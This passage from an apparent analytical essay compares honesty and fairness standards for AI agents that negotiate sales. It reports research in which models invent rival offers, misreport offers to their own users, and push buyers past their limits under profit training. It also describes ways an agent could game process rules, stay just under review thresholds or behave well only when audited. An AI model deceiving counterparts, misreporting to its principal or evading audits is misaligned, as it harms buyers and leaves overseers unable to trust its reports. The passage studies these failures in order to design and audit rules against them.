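The duty about harm applies to the result, but it covers whether somebody loses, not how the gains are shared. Anthropic says Claude should weigh financial harm, including how severe it is, whether the person consented and how vulnerable they are. A buyer who pays $5,900 for a sound car he values at $6,000 has gained $100, so it is hard to call him harmed. Anthropic also includes "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" in a long list of values that Claude has to balance, but doesn't apply it to prices.

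Claude has less freedom to bluff than a lawyer does:

| What the seller's agent does | Lawyer under Rule 4.1 | Claude under its constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to reveal the seller's limit | Allowed | Allowed |
| Says the car is worth $6,500 without believing it | Ordinarily allowed | Not allowed |
| Says the seller won't go below $5,500 when he would | Ordinarily allowed | Not allowed |
| Invents an offer of $5,800 | Probably not allowed | Not allowed |
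| Says a worn gearbox is sound | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Says nothing about the gearbox | Usually allowed, unless it amounts to fraud | Unclear |

Anthropic doesn't let Claude tell even the white lies that many people find acceptable. One of its reasons is that Claude deals with so many people. A human seller who bluffs about his limit risks only his own reputation, but a lie from Claude that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

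The constitution has an exception for *performative* assertions, which both sides know aren't the speaker's own views, as in role-play. "I can't go lower" is arguably performative between two experienced hagglers. But Claude would have to know that the buyer understood it that way, and it has little reason to think so when the buyer is a member of the public shopping for a car.

The last row of the table is unclear because the duty to volunteer information can be outweighed by other considerations, including a business's reasons for not sharing something. But Anthropic also counts selective emphasis and technically true statements as deception if they create a false impression. An agent that praises the engine, tyres and brakes in detail but doesn't mention the gearbox would probably break that rule, while an agent that sends only a photograph and a price might not. The four-part process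 standard is stricter because it requires disclosure in both cases.

A buyer's protection may also depend on whether he is Claude's user. If a dealership runs its own sales chatbot on Claude, a buyer who writes to it is a *user*, and so one of Claude's principals. The dealership can have the chatbot promote its cars and keep some information private, but can't have it deceive him in ways that could harm him, or claim to be human when he sincerely asks. Claude is also supposed to pay attention to users' wellbeing. If a private seller instead sends Claude to bargain on a marketplace, the same buyer is a non-principal. Claude still owes him honesty and consideration, but less than it owes a user. Anthropic acknowledges that roles can be ambiguous when agents work on their own and expects to publish more detailed guidance.

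Another gap is that the honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts, although a buyer reads the same false sentence whether it comes from Claude or from the seller. If a seller asks Claude to draft an email in which he mentions a rival buyer who doesn't exist, the rules on harm apply instead, and Claude has to weigh how much damage the lie could do.

Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude. It wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so some specialised ones may not fully fit. It also warns that its models may not always live up to the document, and some fell short in earlier experiments. Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes in the vending simulation, and informed sellers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about "misleading but technically true" for honesty, which the constitution explicitly counts as deception.

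OpenAI and Microsoft emphasise the relationship between a model and the people in charge of it more. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and for a negotiator it mainly means loyalty to the principal. Honesty is a duty about process and harm minimisation concerns results, but none of the five values covers how to divide a surplus.

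Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). It requires Microsoft's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent with a rule against inventing buyers should therefore leave the car unsold if the only way to sell it is to invent one. This limits the agent's methods, but it protects a car buyer only if the agent's rules protect buyers. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

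### Asking lawyers how agents should bargain

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander, two people familiar with the talks said the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The agents might haggle over goods, settle customer-service disputes or ask for a higher salary. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

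凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the story, adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models whose users want conflicting things. The company was also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how to make it suspicious enough of other agents but not paranoid.

If the reports are right, Anthropic is interested in the outcome of a negotiation as well as the process, but lawyers' professional rules offer little guidance on outcomes. The American Bar Association dropped the duty to be fair and the ban on unconscionable agreements from its draft. The remaining rules mostly govern process and tolerate some bluffing, so copying them would lower the standard of honesty Anthropic already sets for Claude. Individual lawyers may still have useful experience, such as knowing when to advise a client that pushing for the last dollar could ruin a deal.

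Anthropic explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it has to follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. A document like that could have helped in Toronto. If Quinn had been able to show the customer that it could pay no more than $20,000, the customer would have known that an offer of more than $27,000 was a mistake.

A car seller wouldn't want to show the buyer the whole document, because it would include his $4,000 limit. It would make more sense to split it into a public part, covering the agent's authority and rules of conduct, and a private part with the prices.

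Even then, a signed mandate could turn a bluff into a true statement. Suppose a seller who would take $4,000 signs a document that forbids his agent to accept less than $5,500. The agent can truthfully say, "I can't go below $5,500," and even show the buyer the signature. The buyer is just as likely to overestimate the seller's limit as if the agent had lied. The agent could avoid this by adding that the figure limits its own authority and that the seller may be willing to accept less, but few sellers would want it to.

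Frequent check-ins would make the tactic easier to detect, because a buyer could ask the agent to take an offer of $5,000 back to the seller. They would also use up some of the time the seller hired the agent to save.

### Laws that judge the price itself

A few laws do apply an outcome standard without requiring any fault in the process. In France, someone who sells land or a building for less than five-twelfths of its value can ask a court to undo the sale, even if they gave up that right in the contract. For a house worth €120,000, the threshold is €50,000. The rule protects only sellers and doesn't cover movable goods such as cars.

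For a limited time after the authorities declare an emergency, California's price-gouging law bars sellers of essentials from charging more than 10% above their earlier price unless their own costs have risen. A shop that sold bottled water for $2 before an earthquake can't charge more than $2.20 afterwards, however honestly it deals with its customers. The law addresses the kind of exploitation that worries philosophers in the desert case, although a trader who had never sold water before would need a different benchmark.

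These laws compare a price with a market value or an earlier price, as the court did with the freezer in *Jones*. None of them measures each side's share of the surplus. A judge can find out what a house or a freezer normally sells for, but the two sides' limits are much harder to establish.

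## Which standard can be written down, trained and checked?

A developer who writes rules for an AI agent can't observe the two sides' limits any more than a judge can, and the agent may apply the rules in thousands of sales that nobody watches. Whether a rule is specific enough for that job comes down to four tests:

- *Self-check*: can the agent tell, at the time it acts, whether it is complying?
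- *Audit*: can somebody else tell afterwards from the record?
- *Training*: can a developer train an agent to follow the rule, without the agent learning to satisfy only the measurement?
- *Letter*: does the rule still protect people if the agent follows it word for word?

The table applies these tests to the four parts of the process standard, with deception split into false and misleading statements, and to the main rules for dividing the surplus:

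| Rule | Self-check | Audit | Training | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing false | Yes, for facts it has | Yes, against outside records | Mostly | Partly, since true statements can mislead |
| Say nothing misleading | Partly | Partly, since judges disagree | Weakly | Yes |
| Understandable terms | Only by questioning the buyer | Partly | Weakly | Yes, if he really understands |
| Time to decide | Yes, for a set number of hours | Yes, for a set number of hours | Yes | Partly, since some buyers need longer |
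| Equal access to information | Yes | Yes, if somebody keeps the files | Partly | No, if there is too much to read |
| Equal split | No | No | In simulations | Yes, unless hardship raised his limit |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | No | In simulations | Partly, since a cautious buyer pays more |
| Market price | Yes, from an agreed source | Yes | Mostly | Against overcharging, but not against a small share |
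| Contribution or need | Only with agreed measures | Only with agreed measures | Weakly | Depends on the measures |

An equal split fails the self-check and the audit because both require the buyer's limit, which only he knows. But a market price passes both, so some outcome rules are easy to check. Process rules are easy to check when they concern facts, files or hours, and much harder when they depend on what the buyer is thinking.

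### Gaming the process rules

If the agent says that somebody else has offered $5,800, an auditor can look for the offer in the seller's messages. But the seller can ask a friend with no intention of buying to send that offer, and the agent can then report it truthfully. The seller can also withhold the repair history from the agent, and the agent can then honestly say that it knows of no faults. A ban on false statements therefore has to cover what the seller tells the agent as well as what the agent tells the buyer.

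Whether a true statement is misleading depends on what the buyer concludes from it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2, score the same bargaining conversations for honesty. They ranked 16 experiments in almost the same order (correlation 0.979), but drew the line between an outright lie and a misleading truth in different places. An auditor using such judges could be fairly confident about which of two agents was more honest, but less confident that a particular sentence broke the rule.

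If the agent has to test the buyer's understanding by asking who would pay for a gearbox repair, it can tell him the answer just before it asks. He can then answer correctly that he would, without realising that the repair might cost $1,500.

Compliance with a rule that gives the buyer 24 hours to decide is easy to log. But the agent could send the price on Monday evening and the repair history an hour before the deadline on Tuesday. Even if it sends everything at once, 24 hours may be enough for a buyer who knows a mechanic but not for one working a double shift.

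The easiest way to game equal access to information is to disclose too much. Suppose the agent sends a 300-page, 120,000-word file that mentions the worn gearbox on page 212. At 240 words a minute, the buyer would need more than eight hours to read the whole file.

A developer can make these tricks harder by writing the purpose into the rule. The rule could require the agent to list the car's known faults on one page, start the clock only when the buyer has that page, and ask him questions it hasn't just answered. But this rule is also harder to check, because the auditor has to judge whether the page included the right faults and whether the questions were any good.

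An audit also needs a record that both sides trust. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) examined online shops from the point of view of a buyer's AI agent. Before the agent committed to a purchase, the only record of the displayed terms was its own. All four shops studied in depth left either the total price or a refund term undetermined. A private car buyer may not keep any record, so the seller's agent should send him a copy of the whole conversation.

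### What training rewards

Profit is an easy target for training because a program can calculate it after every simulated deal. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model trained on this kind of reward. The model moved from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion and extracted more than twice as much surplus as leading models such as GPT-5.4.

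Training for profit can harm the other side even if nobody intends it. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a seller this way, its honesty fell by up to 0.72 points on their scale from 0 to 4. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. In another, the same trained model played both sides. Its messages were bland pleasantries, much like the untrained model's, but its offers pushed past the other side's limit, so an auditor who read only the messages could have missed the problem.

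Small flaws in a reward can also train an agent to do the wrong thing. Bergemann and colleagues gave their agent zero reward both for sensibly walking away from a bad deal and for accepting a deal worse than its limit. The agent had learned to be selective in an earlier stage of training, and this reward weakened that habit. They suggest adding a penalty for deals that lose money.

A developer could similarly add a penalty for lying. Miceli-Barone and colleagues mention a 2022 project that did this with a hand-written detector of false statements. But the agent avoids the penalty whenever the detector misses a lie. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that rewards alone can't reliably make a negotiator fair, and that the system also has to enforce limits while the agent is running. For example, a separate program could block any message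 about a rival buyer unless there is a matching offer on file. A filter for misleading emphasis is much harder to write.

### Negotiators built to be fair

Without special training, language models reach many agreements, but few are both efficient and fair. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested them on 160 tasks in which the researchers knew what every deal was worth to each side. A Claude model came close to the largest possible total gain in 21.2% of cases, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. But only 8.5% of Claude's results and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were also reasonably equal.

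*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) describes a seller's agent that aims for an equal split. It was tested in negotiations over a used Honda, with a seller's limit of $12,500 and a buyer's limit of $13,500. The agent estimates the surplus from the offers so far. The language model GPT-3.5 then generates five possible offers, and a second network, trained by playing against itself, helps the agent choose among them. The training reward was the smaller of the two sides' gains, but it turned negative if the seller got less than an equal share.

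In this scoring, an equal split at $13,000 gets 0, and a deal that gives one side everything gets −1:

| Seller's agent | Buyer | Average price | Average fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 (100 negotiations) | $12,968 | −0.57 |
| Fairness-trained | GPT-4 (100 negotiations) | $13,062 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 30 people | $12,702 | −0.61 |
| Fairness-trained | 30 people | $13,032 | −0.30 |

GPT-4's average price against the GPT-4 buyer was close to the midpoint, but individual deals often favored one side. Against people, GPT-4 tended to sell too cheaply, and the fairness-trained agent got $330 more on average, so aiming for an equal split helped its principal.

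These results come from one pair of buyer and seller limits. Shea and Yu excluded conversations with people in which their agent's price-handling components failed or GPT-4 sold below its limit, so the table leaves out some of the mistakes that would matter most in practice. They acknowledge that somebody could exploit their agent. On its last turn it accepts any offer at least $100 above the seller's limit, so a buyer who knew this could wait, pay $12,600 and keep $900 of the $1,000 surplus.

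Another approach is to give an agent a moral theory and let it argue. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), pairs of agents debated how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgical slots among eight hospital patients. One agent could consult documents on one of six ethical frameworks. The other had either no framework or instructions to discriminate by characteristics such as age and race. There were 600 three-round debates, covering 50 groups of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of opponent. The agents ran on two older models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

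The measure for Rawls's theory was the proportion of needs met for the worst-off patient. An agent with documents on Rawls averaged 0.668 against a neutral opponent and 0.593 against a biased one. Chaki and colleagues argue that debate moderates bias and can lead to a fairer result than either agent would reach alone, but the biased agent's own final plan scored 0.061, so debate didn't persuade that agent.

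The agents also didn't reliably score highest on the measure that matched their framework. Agents told to give extra weight to disadvantaged patients scored 0.743 for the worst-off patient, higher than the Rawlsian agents. They also beat the utilitarian agents on expected survival, by 5.54 to 5.17. Giving an agent a principle therefore doesn't guarantee that it will follow that principle better than an agent given a different one.

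The measure was easy to satisfy because any amount of a resource counted as meeting a patient's need for it. A plan could give a patient one minute of nursing and get full credit. Training an agent on this score would reward it for spreading resources too thinly to help anyone.

A fair process can also serve as a mathematical objective. In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) study groups that repeatedly choose one option for everybody, without knowing at first how much each member will gain from it. They call a process fair when each of *N* members controls 1/*N* of the probability and assigns it to a favourite option. If two of three people favour option A and the third favours option B, the group should choose A two-thirds of the time and B one-third.

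Caiata and colleagues proved that this rule sometimes conflicts with equal outcomes and sometimes with the largest total gain. They then compared it with five outcome objectives in 7,776 simulated cases with 2–10 members and 2–10 options. These are three of the six:

| Objective | Equal decision power | Equal outcomes | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal decision power | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Equal outcomes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
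| Largest total gain | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Equal decision power had little downside for the groups, and the outcome objectives often gave some members too little say. However, every objective scored at least 0.97 for equal outcomes, so this measure hardly distinguishes between them.

The idea also transfers poorly to the car sale. If the possible prices run from $4,000 to $6,000, the buyer wants $4,000 and the seller wants $6,000. Equal decision power would mean tossing a coin between those two prices, so one side would gain nothing in every sale. The objective also doesn't forbid lying, and honesty is the part of a fair process that matters most to a buyer.

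### Auditing a thousand sales

An auditor can't tell from one price how a sale divided the surplus, but many prices can reveal a pattern. One measure used in Rubio Bizcaino's (2022) *Investigation of the fairness metrics in automated negotiations* is how much final results vary across repeated negotiations. It is based on the principle that similar parties should get similar treatment.

Suppose a dealership's agent sells 1,000 used cars in a year, 200 of them to buyers with weaker English. An auditor pairs each of these 200 with a fluent buyer who bought the same model in the same month, with similar mileage and condition. The buyers with weaker English paid $240 more on average. The price differences had a standard deviation of $1,200 across the pairs.

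An auditor could learn almost nothing from one pair. If the differences follow a bell curve, the buyer with weaker English pays more in about 58% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is $1,200 / √200, or about $85, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about $74 to $406. With only 20 pairs, it would run from about −$286 to $766, and the auditor couldn't rule out a gap of zero.

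The auditor can conclude that buyers with weaker English paid more for similar cars, about $48,000 in total, and that chance is an unlikely explanation. This doesn't require knowing anybody's limit. But the sales records leave several questions open:

- *Cause.* These buyers may have been in more of a hurry, or the matching may have missed differences between the cars.
- *Shares of the surplus.* If they valued the cars more highly, they may have kept as much of the surplus as fluent buyers did.
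- *Individual victims.* Perhaps all 200 paid $240 extra, or perhaps 40 paid $1,200 extra and the rest paid nothing extra.
- *Lost sales.* Buyers who refused a high price and left don't appear in the records.

To find out whether language caused the gap, the auditor could send the agent scripted buyers who differ only in how well they write English. The auditor would choose the buyers' limits, so this test could also measure each side's share of the surplus.

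Research on language models gives some reason to run such a test, though it compares languages rather than levels of fluency. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) found that switching between English and Korean shifted a Qwen model's rate of agreement by about 14 percentage points, but the confidence interval reached zero. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) found only small differences in how buyers and sellers split the gains when models bargained in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati.

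If a rule only prohibits a price gap between groups, the dealership could also game it by raising fluent buyers' prices by $240. An auditor should therefore compare both groups' prices with the market as well as with each other.

### When the user is present

An agent may behave differently in real sales than in tests with scripted buyers. One possible reason is that its own principal is taking part. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games, including the sale of a used car, the sale of a bike and the division of camping supplies. The runs used eight models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

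In some runs, the agent got a written description of what its user wanted and bargained alone. In others, a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, gave it instructions, answered its questions and approved or rejected the deal. A passive version of the user answered every message with something like "I'll leave it to you." The rates in this table are the percentages of runs in which an agent misbehaved at least once:

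| Measure | No user | Passive user | Active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the user's payout | – | −0.3% | +13.7% |
| Misconduct towards the counterpart | 2.6% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| Misconduct towards the user | – | 8.6% | 14.3% |

Misconduct towards the counterpart included false accounts of the negotiation and threats to turn to other buyers when there were none. Misconduct towards the user was mostly misreporting, such as saying the other side had offered $52 when it had offered $48. Agents also described a user's flexible preference as a fixed requirement more often in runs with an active user (17.4%) than in runs without a user (2.9%).

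Individual models differed widely from the averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards its user in 50% of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Terra's misconduct towards the counterpart even fell slightly when a user was present. In the car sale, an active user raised the payout by only 1.4%, partly because the researchers counted the whole price as the seller's payout instead of the gain above a limit.

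Longer conversations explained about a third of the increase in misconduct towards counterparts. Pan and colleagues don't know what caused the rest. Misconduct had almost no correlation with the agents' payouts, so an auditor who looked only at prices would have missed it.

From these averages, a developer who tested the agents without users would expect misconduct towards the buyer in about 2.6% of sales. If all the sellers took an active part once the agents were in use, the figure would be nearer 5.5%. The agents could therefore pass a test that allowed misconduct in 3% of sales and fail the same standard in use.

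In a smaller comparison with four models, Pan and colleagues let users read the whole conversation between the agents. Misconduct towards the user hardly changed (13.9%, compared with 13.4%), and misconduct towards the counterpart didn't fall either. They didn't test whether agents behave better when they think an auditor is watching. An agent that could recognise an audit might keep to either standard only during the audit, and so pass every announced inspection.

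It is therefore safer to check a random sample of ordinary sales after they happen, where the principal was as involved as usual. A good automated judge could make this affordable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged the conversations in this study, scored 0.90 for agreement with one researcher's labels on 229 messages, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 Mini scored only 0.16, so an auditor who used a cheaper judge could miss much of the misconduct or make many false accusations.

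### Three specifications for the car sale

A developer could give the car-selling agent *process rules only*:

1. Say nothing false, and don't create a false impression by leaving things out.
2. List the car's known faults on one page before the buyer makes an offer, and attach the full records.
3. Explain every charge and liability in plain words, and correct any misunderstanding before he signs.
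4. Keep each offer open for 24 hours after he has the list, unless the car really sells to somebody else.
5. Treat every buyer politely and under the same rules of sale.
6. Within these rules, get the highest price you can.

*Outcome rules only* could be much shorter:

1. Estimate the buyer's limit.
2. Sell only at a price that gives the seller 40–60% of the estimated surplus.

A third specification could combine the *process rules with a price review*, by adding these to the first list:

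7. Before bargaining starts, record the median price of recent sales of similar cars, from a source the seller doesn't control.
8. If the agreed price is more than 10% above or below this benchmark, hold the contract. A reviewer who had no part in the sale then checks the conversation and gives both sides the benchmark, and either of them can withdraw or make a new offer.

Suppose the benchmark is $5,000 and the agent correctly estimates the buyer's limit at $6,000. The outcome rules then allow prices from $4,800 to $5,200, and the review covers prices below $4,500 or above $5,500. The four original sales turn out like this:

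| Sale | Process rules only | Outcome rules only | Process rules with a price review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, $5,900 | Allowed | Forbidden | Held for review |
| Invented rival, $5,000 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden, but the price triggers no review |
| Honest, $5,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Invented rival, $5,900 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, and held for review |

The reviewer would find nothing wrong with the agent's conduct in the honest sale at $5,900. But the review, like the disclosure test, would probably lead the buyer to offer less, so it could change the price without anyone calculating the surplus.

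The outcome rules depend heavily on the agent's estimate. An agent that mistakenly put the buyer's limit at $7,000 would have to refuse the honest sale at $5,000, because that price would seem to give the seller only a third of the surplus.

The price review depends on the benchmark instead. If similar cars sold for $5,900, the lopsided sale at that price would go through without a review, while the sale at $5,000 would be held because the seller might be accepting too little. A fixed 10% band may also suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues designed their negotiation test to accept a reference price for each product and its historical low and high, and a dealership could use that range to set a separate band for each model.

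The price review is still weakest at catching lies in sales made at ordinary prices. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sales involve an invented rival but stay inside the price band. If the auditor also reads a random 5% of all conversations, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, provided the auditor recognises the lie.

An agent could also stay just inside the band. At $5,499 it would avoid a review and still give the seller 75% of the surplus. A single sale at that price wouldn't look suspicious, but an auditor who plotted a year of sales would see many bunched just below the threshold.
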